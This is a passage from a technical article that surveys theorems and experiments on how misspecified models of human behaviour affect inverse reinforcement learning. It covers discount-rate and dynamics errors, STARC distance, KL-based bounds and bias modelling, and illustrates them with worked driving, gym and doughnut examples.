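The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when two reward functions order all policies the same way, and 1 exactly when they order them in opposite ways. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

Suppose a driver chooses among the same three roads every day. One reward function values them at 10, 9 and 0, and another at 10, 0 and 9. The first step here amounts to subtracting the average, 6.33, from each reward. After the other two steps, the distance is 0.82. Both reward functions rank the same road highest, but they differ greatly on the other two, and the STARC distance depends on the whole ordering.

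The case for STARC is that it tracks how much harm a wrong reward function could do. Let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under R₁. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. The left side is what someone with reward function R₁ loses when a planner trusts R₂ and switches from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst that this person could get. A matching lower bound guarantees that, when the distance is large, some switch of this kind really is costly. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

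Skalse and Abate use this measure to state exactly which errors the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates. The inferred reward function is always within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward function is within ε of the person's own. The same holds for the entropy model. This condition is hard to check because the analyst doesn't know how people's rewards produce their behaviour, so Skalse and Abate turned to particular kinds of error.

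### Slightly wrong about behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that, if a behavioural model is continuous, predicting behaviour almost perfectly does not guarantee recovering almost the right reward function. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann-rational and entropy models. For any such model, and any margin of error in behaviour, there is a process that always stays within the margin yet leads the analyst to a reward function with the opposite ordering to the true one.

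The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between their options. At β = 1, a driver who prefers road A by 0.02 takes it on 50.5% of mornings, and one who prefers road B by 0.02 takes A on 49.5%. If the first driver's habits lower the figure by one percentage point, the analyst infers that the driver prefers B. An analyst who estimates the policy from a limited number of mornings could easily be off by that much.

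Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this isn't very worrying in itself, since few people are so close to indifferent about everything. The driver also loses only 0.02 a morning from the mistake. STARC rates it as the largest possible error because it measures loss as a share of the most the driver could lose, which here is almost nothing. Skalse and Abate show that considering only reward functions above some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward function larger without making any preference stronger. For example, a large bonus for driving onto a bridge, cancelled by a large penalty for driving off it, can make the numbers as big as one likes while the driver still barely cares which road to take.

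A tighter restriction restores a guarantee. Suppose the analyst has the right discount rate and dynamics, and knows that the driver's preferences are neither very weak nor very strong once this padding is removed. The Boltzmann-rational model never assigns the same behaviour to two different orderings, apart from differences of scale. Within those limits, clearly different orderings must therefore produce behaviour that differs by at least some fixed amount, so a smaller error can't make the analyst mistake one for the other. The theorem's warning applies when the person is nearly indifferent, or when the analyst can't rule that out.

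### Slightly wrong about the discount rate

The result on discount rates is harder to dismiss, because it applies to people with strong preferences too. It depends on potential shaping, whose additions cancel over a whole trip if the planner discounts at the rate used for the shaping. Suppose someone shapes a reward function for rate γ₁ and then adds up the trip at rate γ₂. Each place the driver passes through collects γ₁Φ on the way in and gives back only γ₂Φ on the way out, so the additions come to

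−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term depends only on the starting point, so it is the same for every policy. The second is zero when the two rates are equal, but if they differ even slightly it can be arbitrarily large, because there is no bound on the size of Φ.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an example involving three places. A driver can go straight from the start to the destination or pass through a third place, say a bridge. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount rate of 0.95, but the driver's real rate is 0.94. The analyst could take any reward function that fits the driver's behaviour, add 9,500 for driving onto the bridge and subtract 10,000 for driving off it. At the assumed rate of 0.95, the later penalty is worth 9,500 when the driver enters the bridge, so the two changes cancel. The new reward function therefore fits the behaviour exactly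 as well as the old one, and the analyst can't use the data to choose between them. At the driver's real rate of 0.94, the penalty is worth only 9,400, so the new function adds 100 per visit to the bridge, enough to outweigh any ordinary reason for choosing a route. Reversing the signs of the two changes would subtract 100 per visit instead.

The general theorem covers every behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard ones. If the assumed and true discount rates differ at all, such a model can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where at least one choice affects what happens next, and for any discount rate used to compare the reward functions.

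The figure of 0.5 comes from two cases. If the comparison between reward functions uses the driver's rate, the analyst's model allows two that fit equally well and have opposite orderings, so the answer could be as wrong as possible. If the comparison uses the analyst's rate, two drivers whose reward functions are opposites at 0.95 may behave identically, because both discount at 0.94. The analyst sees the same policy from both drivers and so gives the same answer for both. Their reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, so that answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

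The result matters because analysts seldom have good grounds for choosing a discount rate. Skalse and Abate observe that IRL users tend to pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily, that the rate a person used is often hard to work out afterwards, and that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

### Slightly wrong about the world

The theorem on transition dynamics has the same form. If the analyst's beliefs about where actions lead differ from the truth for even one action in one state, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Here the ambiguity comes from redistributing reward across the possible next states, which preserves an action's average reward only for one particular set of transition probabilities.

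Suppose an analyst thinks a tunnel jams on 10% of trips, when it actually jams on 11%. At the analyst's rate, a reward function that gives 0 for a clear run and −10 for a jam averages −1 per trip, and one that gives −1,001 for a clear run and +8,999 for a jam also averages −1. At the true rate, the first averages −1.1 and the second averages +99.

Skalse and Abate also give a less artificial case, set on a grid with a slippery floor. A person who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. Suppose Ann gets 1 for any step that takes her right, whether straight or diagonal, and −1 for any step that takes her left. Ben gets −1 for a step straight right and +2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Both get 0 for steps straight up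 or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns each of them 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so they behave identically. On a dry floor, Ann would want to go right and Ben would want to go left. An analyst who doesn't know that the floor is slippery has to infer the same reward for both, and it will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

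### How far the worst case reaches

Skalse and Abate conclude that it will be very, perhaps prohibitively, difficult to guarantee that IRL draws accurate conclusions about real people's preferences. A guarantee is hard to get because their definition of robustness has to hold for every possible reward function, so a single person whom the analyst would misread is enough to violate it. The theorems establish that such people are possible for any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, but not how common they are.

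The examples suggest that such large errors may be rare. An error of 0.01 in the discount rate produced a bonus of 100 only because the reward function contained a bonus of 9,500 and a penalty of 10,000 that almost cancel. With a potential of 10 instead of 10,000, the same error produces a bonus of only 0.1 per visit. An algorithm biased towards small or simple reward functions would be unlikely to choose one with such large, nearly cancelling terms. Its answer can still be wrong if the person's true reward function is extreme, but if the inferred and true reward functions are both moderate, the answer need not be far off.

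Skalse and Abate themselves note that an analyst who can rule out enough reward functions in advance may escape their negative results, which need pairs of reward functions that look the same to the analyst but have very different orderings. Their 2023 paper gives the extreme case of reward functions that reward only a single step. If a driver cares only about getting home, and every turn leads where it should, the shortest route is best at any discount rate, so an error in the rate does no harm. But most people care about more than one thing, and the restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it. A limit that excludes bonuses of 9,500 might also exclude the true reward function of a parent driving a sick child to hospital.

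The restricted set of reward functions needn't be certain to contain the true one. Suppose it does so with 95% probability, the algorithm chooses from the set whenever it can, and the model is robust within it. The inferred reward function is then close to the true one with at least 95% probability. The paper that describes this approach doesn't identify a realistic set for which it works. In their long article of late 2024, Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis carries over to more general definitions, including some that account for prior knowledge about the person or the algorithm's inductive biases.

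The theorems are also limited because they compare the true and inferred reward functions at a single discount rate and under a single set of dynamics. A planner that keeps the analyst's mistakes along with the inferred reward function can do better than this comparison suggests. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver discounts at 0.94, but the analyst and the planner both use 0.95. The analyst chose the reward function R_h to reproduce the driver's actual choice probabilities at 0.95. The distortion in R_h therefore cancels out the error in the discount rate, and the actions that look best to the planner are in fact best for the driver. If someone later corrects the discount rate to 0.94 without inferring the reward function again, the planner may choose badly. The same reasoning applies to the dynamics, so fixing one mistake can make a previously harmless one harmful.

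All these results also assume that the analyst has unlimited data and so knows the policy exactly. Skalse and Abate expect similar results with large but finite datasets, and they suggest studying finite data in further work.

### People who change their minds

In the theorem on discount rates, the person and the analyst each discount exponentially, by a factor that stays the same at every step. Research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes human behaviour better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow any discount function d(t), where d(t) is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to a reward t steps away, and an immediate reward has a weight of 1.

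Exponential discounting is the only kind under which people never change their preferences merely because time has passed. With any other kind, the best policy is no longer clear. Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

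There are three consistent ways to act on these preferences. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naïve person buys it, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and so never buys it. Skalse and Abate define a noisy, Boltzmann-style version of each, and ask what an analyst could learn from the resulting behaviour.

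They find that even an analyst who has the right model and unlimited data generally can't work out what the person would do under a different form of discounting. For exponential discounting at a rate γ, the behaviour doesn't determine the optimal policy unless d(1), the weight on a reward one step away, equals γ. This holds in almost any environment where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. In the gym example d(1) is 0.5, so the problem arises at any exponential rate other than 0.5.

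The gym example shows why this matters for preference elicitation. At β = 1, the naïve person buys a membership 73% of the time and, having bought one, exercises 27% of the time. A second naïve person, who gets a reward of 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and no later benefit, makes the same choices with exactly the same probabilities, so a system cannot tell the two apart from their behaviour at the gym. Suppose the system plans for both with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, to help them act on their goals without being swayed by short-term temptation. For the first person, buying and exercising is worth 8.9, and the system should encourage it. The second person does best to buy the membership and not exercise.

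This result is about ambiguity, since it assumes the analyst knows the person's discount function. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the effects of a wrong discount function and the question of which of the three types best describes people. Confusing the types would also be a serious error. A sophisticated person who badly wants to be fit may never buy a gym membership, and an analyst who assumes that person is resolute will conclude that they don't think fitness is worth the effort.

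## The case that better models of people give better rewards

No model of how people choose will ever be exactly right, so researchers improving these models need to know whether reducing a model's error also reduces the error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They argue that learning rewards from people seems doomed if small modelling errors can ruin the inference, but that work on modelling people is worthwhile if more accurate models give more accurate rewards. They prove a theorem in support of each possibility and consider the encouraging one more important.

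Both theorems describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ, such as a driver's weights on time and tolls. The person's true list is θ*. To measure the error in a model, Hong and colleagues compare what the person really does with what the model predicts for someone with reward θ*. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(a | s) ln [p(a | s) / q(a | s, θ*)], with the sum over all actions a in s

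Here p is the person's real probability of taking action a, and q is the model's. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if the two agree and grows when the model gives too little probability to actions the person often takes.

### A bias built to mislead

The discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. However tight the limit on the KL divergence, some bias within that limit still makes the inferred reward wildly wrong.

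Continuous actions make this possible because a finite record touches only a few points in the range. Suppose a car logs 100 steering angles, and we put a window around each one, making the windows so narrow that the driver had only a one-in-a-million chance of steering into any of them. Outside the windows, the model with the true reward matches the driver exactly. Inside them, it gives every angle a probability density about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) too low. The KL divergence is only about 0.00001 nats, because the driver almost never steers into a window. But every recorded angle lies inside a window, so the log-likelihood of the record under the true reward drops by 1,000, and almost any other reward function will fit the record better.

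Hong and colleagues regard biases of this sort as contrived. In the steering example, someone would have to look at the record first and then place the errors around it, and ordinary habits don't work like that. Another day's driving would also expose the problem, since the new angles would almost certainly fall outside the windows. Skalse and Abate's theorem about small changes in behaviour, by contrast, holds even with unlimited data, but it applies only to a person who barely cares which option she gets.

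### The encouraging theorem

The second theorem puts a limit on how wrong the inferred reward θ̂ can be:

expected value of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL

The left side is the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true lists. The KL divergence on the right is averaged over the states the person visits. The theorem requires both the person's real policy and the model to be strongly log-concave in θ, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downward everywhere by at least some fixed amount c.

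Hong and colleagues explain this condition with a choice between chocolate and vanilla. Let θ be how much more someone likes chocolate than vanilla, and suppose that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. As θ increases, the log-probability that she picks chocolate rises more and more slowly, so the curve is concave. A stronger taste for chocolate never makes her more likely to pick vanilla, so an observer who sees her pick chocolate knows to raise the estimate of θ.

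The curve's bend is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks chocolate. It is 0.25 when she picks each flavour half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as her preference gets stronger, because someone with θ = 6 behaves almost exactly like someone with θ = 7. The bend therefore has a minimum above zero only if θ has limits. If θ lies between −2 and 2, that minimum, c, is about 0.105.

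Suppose her true θ is 1. The model predicts that she picks chocolate 73% of the time, but she picks it only 70% of the time because it is on a lower shelf. The KL divergence is 0.0024 nats, so the theorem limits the error in θ to at most 0.21. From the 70%, the observer infers that θ is 0.85, so the actual error is 0.15. But if θ could lie anywhere between −6 and 6, c would be only 0.0025 and the limit would be 1.4, which is larger than her true θ.

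With unlimited data, the argument for such a bound is short. The observer chooses θ̂ because it gives the record the highest likelihood. No model can predict the person better on average than her own probabilities do, so the average log-likelihood at θ̂ can exceed that at θ* by at most the KL divergence between the person and the model at θ*. The average log-likelihood peaks at θ̂ and bends downward by at least c, so at θ*, a distance d away, it must be at least (c/2)d² lower. Hence (c/2)d² ≤ KL. Because the distance is squared, researchers have to cut the KL divergence to a quarter to halve the error that the theorem allows.

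### When log-concavity fails

Log-concavity is a demanding condition, and Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. A choice that keeps options open can also violate the condition. Suppose that chocolate is worth θ to someone and vanilla is worth −θ. She can stay at home, which is worth 0, or go to a food hall that sells both. She can buy whichever she prefers there, so the trip is worth the larger of θ and −θ. The Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 predicts that she goes 50% of the time if she is indifferent (θ = 0), and 88% of the time if she loves either chocolate (θ = 2) or vanilla (θ = −2). The probability of going is lowest at θ = 0 and rises in both directions, so an observer who sees only that she went can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate of θ.

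The dip can disappear if the observer also sees what she bought. Under the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1 and no discounting, the probability that she goes to the food hall and buys chocolate is

exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + exp(−θ) + 1)

and the logarithm of this bends downward everywhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove results that explain how general this is. They study the entropy model with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If actions have certain outcomes, the log-likelihood of a complete record is always concave. If chance plays a part, concavity can fail for a finite record, though it holds for the average over an unlimited one. They also study a way of fitting the reward that agrees with maximum likelihood on average and has no false peaks for any record.

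Their results imply a version of the encouraging theorem that doesn't need each choice to be log-concave. The short argument above uses only the bend in the average log-likelihood, so it works for the entropy model with unlimited data, however the person behaves, provided that the observer has the right dynamics and the average curve has some minimum bend c. This weaker condition helps because single choices can't meet the stricter one when the reward has many weights. A one-off choice among four options depends on only three differences in value, so with more than three weights, some change to them has no effect on that choice. Over a long record, different choices can reveal different weights.

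Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the squared error of the estimate falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trips. If the model is wrong, however, this error is measured from the best-fitting reward, which may differ from the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same distinction. When people don't choose as the model assumes, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it may not be their own. In the ice-cream example, more purchases would bring the estimate closer to 0.85, but the remaining error of 0.15 would disappear only if the observer took account of the shelf.

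### Biased players and a moon landing

Hong and colleagues also tested whether better models of people give better rewards in practice. They began with three gridworlds, simple maps on which a simulated person moves from square to square. In one set of tests, the person had an illusion of control and believed their moves were more reliable than they were. In another, the person was myopic and gave too little weight to later rewards.

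Hong and colleagues then moved to Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. Some simulated players planned with the wrong physics, and others were only half-trained. Finally, 10 people provided demonstrations. Nobody can write down a real person's policy, so the researchers trained a policy to copy the demonstrations and modelled the people as blends of this cloned policy and a near-optimal one.

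The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the behaviour, which agrees with the encouraging theorem. The biases in these tests are also more realistic than the adversarial one, since nobody designed them to mislead the observer. The tests therefore support the view that ordinary biases don't behave like the windows around the steering angles.

The blending test is less informative than it looks, however. A blend has the form

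model = (1 − w) × near-optimal policy + w × cloned policy

As w rises from 0 to 1, the model moves straight towards the policy that represents the player, and the KL divergence falls to zero. Every step is an improvement by construction. Researchers who study real people don't know the true policy. They try to improve a model by adding one psychological effect at a time, and this can move the model further from the true policy.

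Suppose chocolate is worth 2 more than vanilla to a shopper. She is inattentive, which halves the effect of this preference on her choices, but a display by the till adds 1 to the log-odds that she picks chocolate. The log-odds are then 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so she picks chocolate 88% of the time. An observer who ignores both effects infers a preference of 2, which is correct only because the effects happen to cancel. An observer who models her inattention correctly but ignores the display infers a preference of 4.

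This example is consistent with the theorem, because the second observer's model is worse in Hong and colleagues' sense. Given the shopper's true preference, it predicts that she picks chocolate 73% of the time, while the simpler model predicts the correct 88%. But neither observer can tell this from the record, because each model fits the 88% perfectly when it uses its own estimate of her preference. The KL divergence in the theorem depends on the true reward, which is what the observers are trying to learn. A test that blends a model towards the right answer can't show how often researchers who don't know that answer would move in the right direction.

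Other simulations show that a correct model can help a lot. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared observers who knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with observers who always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. On random decision problems and a driving task, assuming the wrong model worsened the inferred reward far more than changing the type of irrationality did. In one grid, a person who sees no more than four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one is out of sight. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. These tests compare a correct model with a default, so they don't show how the inferred reward changes as a model gradually improves.

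The worst failures in the earlier simulations of wrong option lists also fit the encouraging theorem better than one might expect, because the robot's model of the person was badly wrong as well as the reward it inferred. In Freedman and colleagues' lava example, the robot wrongly assumed that a person who crossed five squares of lava could have taken a path across only one or two. For someone who hates lava, the robot's model gave the path she took a probability of 1.3%, while the real probability was 73%.

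### Two theorems about one mistake

In two corollaries, Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to an observer who is wrong about the transition dynamics or the discount rate. In each case, their bound on the error in the inferred reward is proportional to the size of the mistake. Skalse and Abate found that neither mistake can be small enough to guarantee a good answer. Both results can hold because the two papers define a good answer differently and make different assumptions about the reward.

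Hong and colleagues measure how far apart two reward functions are by Euclidean distance, which Skalse and Abate consider misleading, but a small Euclidean distance does limit the loss in absolute terms. If every inferred reward is within 0.01 of the true one, and γ is 0.95, then the value of any policy is off by at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. A planner that picks the policy with the highest inferred value therefore loses at most 0.4. Skalse and Abate's STARC distance instead reflects the loss as a share of the difference in value between the person's best and worst policies. A loss of 0.4 is minor if that difference is 100 and severe if it is 0.5. Which measure is better depends on whether the user of the reward knows how large the difference is.

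A deeper disagreement is whether the data single out one reward function. Hong and colleagues assume that the true reward fits the data better than any other, but Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. They also call another assumption, strong log-concavity, "a rather opaque condition" and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues themselves list these assumptions as limitations that later work should remove.

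The bend c connects these two objections. For the entropy model with weighted features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the average log-likelihood is flat in some direction exactly when changing the weights in that direction leaves behaviour the same. If such a direction exists, c is zero, so 2/c is infinite and the encouraging theorem sets no limit on the error. Potential shaping creates such directions, and Skalse and Abate's proof about discount rates relies on them.

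Whether a flat direction exists depends on which rewards the observer considers. In the earlier bridge example, one direction was flat because the bonus for driving onto the bridge and the penalty for driving off it cancelled at the assumed discount rate. If the observer instead uses a single weight for crossing the bridge, this combination isn't available and the flat direction disappears. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers the set of all reward functions, which always includes such combinations. Hong and colleagues' theorem is useful when a few weights describe the reward and behaviour reveals all of them. But those weights may not be able to express what the person wants. For example, a single weight for the bridge can't describe a driver who dislikes it only in high winds.

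When the reward has a single weight, the error in the inferred reward shrinks smoothly as the error in the assumed discount rate shrinks. Suppose a commuter can give up 1 unit of reward now for a benefit of θ ten steps later, or do nothing. She discounts at 0.94, while the observer assumes 0.95 and gets everything else right. The observer infers a benefit of (0.94/0.95)¹⁰ θ, which is 10% too low. If her true rate were 0.949, the estimate would be only 1% too low. The error also grows with the delay. If the benefit came after 100 steps, an observer who assumed 0.95 instead of 0.94 would underestimate it by 65%.

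The two sets of theorems also differ in scope. Hong and colleagues bound the error for a given person by the model's average error over the states she visits, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function. An average is closer to what most users of IRL need, but it can hide mistakes about rare situations. Suppose a driver's dislike of a steep hill affects only one decision in a thousand. If the model is off by 0.1 nats at that decision and exact elsewhere, the average KL divergence is 0.0001. But the average bend for that weight can't exceed 0.25/1,000, so 2/c is at least 8,000, and the bound allows an error of about 0.9 in how much she dislikes the hill. A planner who sends her over the hill every day would be relying on the least certain part of the estimate.

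### A guarantee of 640 nats

Even where all the assumptions hold, the bounds may be too loose to be useful. For two discount rates γ₁ and γ₂, Hong and colleagues' Corollary 5 relies on a limit on the KL divergence, which works out as

2 × number of actions × maximum reward × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Suppose there are four actions, the maximum reward is 1, and the two discount rates are 0.99 and 0.95. A person who earned the maximum reward at every step would have a discounted total of 100 at the first rate and 20 at the second. The last part of the formula is the difference between these totals, 80, so the bound is 2 × 4 × 80 = 640 nats.

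Assuming that people choose at random could give an observer a lower limit on the KL divergence than Corollary 5 does. A model that gives each of four actions a probability of 25% has a KL divergence of at most ln 4, about 1.4 nats, whatever the person does. If one discount rate is 0.99, the other has to be within about 0.00002 of it before Corollary 5 gives a limit below 1.4 nats. Published estimates of human discount rates differ by far more than that. The limit on the squared error in the reward is 2/c times the limit on the KL divergence, and 2/c can be large.

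The real error can be small even when the bound is loose. Suppose the commuter's benefit is 4 and arrives after ten steps. She accepts the cost 76% of the time, and the model with the wrong discount rate predicts 80%. The KL divergence is about 0.005 nats, while the bound is 53. Corollary 5 proves that the error goes to zero as the two rates converge, but it can't be used to judge whether an error of 0.01 or 0.04 is acceptable.

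### What would settle the dispute

A theorem could settle the dispute in favour of Hong and colleagues only if it limited how much a planner can lose by using the inferred reward, including in new environments. The limit would have to be small enough to be useful when behavioural errors are as large as those real people make, and hold for a set of reward functions broad enough to include what those people want.

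Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) come close to such a theorem in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the entropy model and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The learner can choose which of several environments to watch the demonstrator in, such as different road conditions in a driving simulator. They prove that, in every one of them, the planner's loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. If the demonstrator departs from the model, for instance because the learner assumes the wrong level of randomness, there is an extra loss proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score on their own objective, which includes the reward for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results imply that this shortfall equals α times the KL divergence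 over a whole trip, so it is essentially the same measure of error that Hong and colleagues use.

Villin and colleagues don't need to assume that the data fit only one reward function. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in all the available environments, confusing them does no harm there. It may do harm in a new environment, and their bound for that case has a separate term that only a wider choice of environments, not more demonstrations, can reduce.

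Their simulations suggest that this term matters. They used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. This loss averaged 0.18 when the learner had watched only one environment, and about 0.03 when it had watched ten that all differed clearly from one another. When the ten differed unevenly, watching them in turn reduced the loss only from 0.24 to 0.20, but choosing the most informative ones reduced it to 0.13.

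The demonstrators in these simulations followed the entropy model exactly, so the simulations don't test the theorem's claim about people who depart from it. In another experiment the learner could choose among 100 mazes, and it often chose ones where the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. A demonstrator who follows the entropy model wanders at random in such a maze, and the learner correctly infers that all the squares within reach are equally good. A real person might walk along the walls or give up and stand still, and the learner would then infer that the person likes walls or that square.

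An experiment with real people could test whether the extra loss stays proportional to the model's error. Researchers could pay participants according to a reward function hidden from the learner, and record what they do in several environments. Since the researchers know the reward, they could measure each participant's KL divergence from the model directly, then have a planner act on the inferred reward in a new environment and measure its loss. If the loss rose in proportion to the divergence across many people and kinds of bias, and stayed small compared with the payments at stake, Hong and colleagues would be right about tasks of that kind. If the loss was often large even for participants whom the model predicted almost perfectly, Skalse and Abate's worst case would be a problem in practice as well as in theory.

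## The case for modelling human error explicitly

An analyst can make a behavioural model more realistic by including people's mistakes. A model that allows for false beliefs, temptation or short-sightedness can explain an odd choice without assuming an odd preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built an IRL method on this idea in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They object to treating every mistake as random noise, because if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from the option she prefers, an analyst who expects only noise will conclude that she doesn't prefer it.

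### Temptation on the way to lunch

In their main example, a simulated person crosses a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the doughnut shops and she goes in there instead. Her route makes little sense if she wanted a doughnut all along, because the other branch was closer to where she started.

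Evans and colleagues explain the walk with hyperbolic discounting, as in Alice's case, where a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + kd. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and lunch at the café is worth 10, also a step after arrival. The walker starts five steps from the doughnut shop, and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/6 − 10/7, or about 0.24, and the café is worth 10/9, or about 1.1, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the café only 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in.

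This person is naïve, in the same sense as the gym member who expects to exercise and then goes home. She assumes that at the door she will still weigh the doughnut as she does now, from five steps away. A sophisticated person with the same preferences knows that at the door the delay will be zero and she will give in. For her, the short route leads to a doughnut worth 0.24, so she takes a detour that avoids the shop. It is three steps longer but leads to a lunch worth 10/12, or about 0.83.

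The analyst doesn't know in advance which kind of person is walking, so the method infers everything together:

Pr(R, b, k, β, type | record) ∝ Pr(record | R, b, k, β, type) × Pr(R, b, k, β, type)

Here b is what the person believes about the world, such as which shops are open. Her type is whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naïve or sophisticated. The analyst learns from her walk to the doughnut shop that she either chooses very erratically or is naïve. If she is naïve, she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. With the numbers above, the café's later benefit must then be between about 2 and 20. If it were lower, she wouldn't have set off for the café, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the doughnuts.

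Modelling error explicitly can reverse the conclusion about what a person prefers. In another example, the person ends up with doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes the detour to the café on the other. A model without time-inconsistency treats the detour as noise and implies that she prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues, which includes time-inconsistency, gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

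They had no real person's preferences to check this against, so they asked onlookers what they would infer, on the assumption that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier trips gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people saw a single trip with no background and wrote their own explanations. The model and this second group agreed on the three most likely explanations, but temptation ranked below false beliefs (perhaps the walker didn't know that the closer branch was open) and ordinary preferences (perhaps she liked the other branch more).

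When 50 people saw the three trips, 54% said she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as a match for their model's 59%. However, they put the margin of error at 7 percentage points, so an even split would fit the answers too. Still, the experiment suggests that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the favourite.

### When a known bias helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that a biased person can reveal more about her reward function than a perfectly rational one, provided that the observer knows the bias. To study many biases at once, they start from the Bellman update, the rule by which a rational planner works out the value V of each state from the values of the states that may follow:

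V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

They then change one part of the rule at a time.

| Part of the rule | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Replace it with an average that favours better actions | Random mistakes, as in the Boltzmann-rational model |
| P | Raise each probability to a power n and rescale | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
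| P | Shift probability towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| R | Shrink large gains and losses, and give losses a different weight | Loss aversion |
| The sum of R and later value | Count mainly the highest reward along the way | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| γ | Lower it, stop after a few steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

For example, if a move works 80% of the time, a person with an illusion of control (n = 2) plans as if it worked 94% of the time.

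Chan and colleagues simulated these biases on 20 small random problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. They told the observer the exact bias and measured how much probability it put on the true reward. With enough data, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a rational one for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion.

An observer can tell two reward functions apart only if they lead to different behaviour. Chan and colleagues gave a simulated driver one of four reward functions and had it merge into traffic. A driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. One that planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged normally otherwise. An observer who began by giving each reward function a 25% probability typically still gave the true one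 about 25% after watching the seven-step driver, compared with about 44% after watching the five-step driver and 50% after watching the three-step driver.

Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some biased way of planning reveals it completely. Boltzmann-rational behaviour can reveal the full reward in a choice between two actions, as in the earlier example of roads A and B. These results show only what is possible, and they apply to an observer who knows the whole policy.

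An observer needs to know a person's bias, because treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour altogether. In the random problems, an observer who ignores the behaviour gives each reward function a probability of 1 in 64. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann-rationality may become confident in the wrong reward function and give the true one a probability lower than that.

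Nobody will know a real person's bias exactly, but a rough model of it can still help. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, such as discounting future rewards heavily and planning only a few steps ahead. But Chan and colleagues accept that an observer needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would at least make the bias known.

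### Drivers who overlook ice

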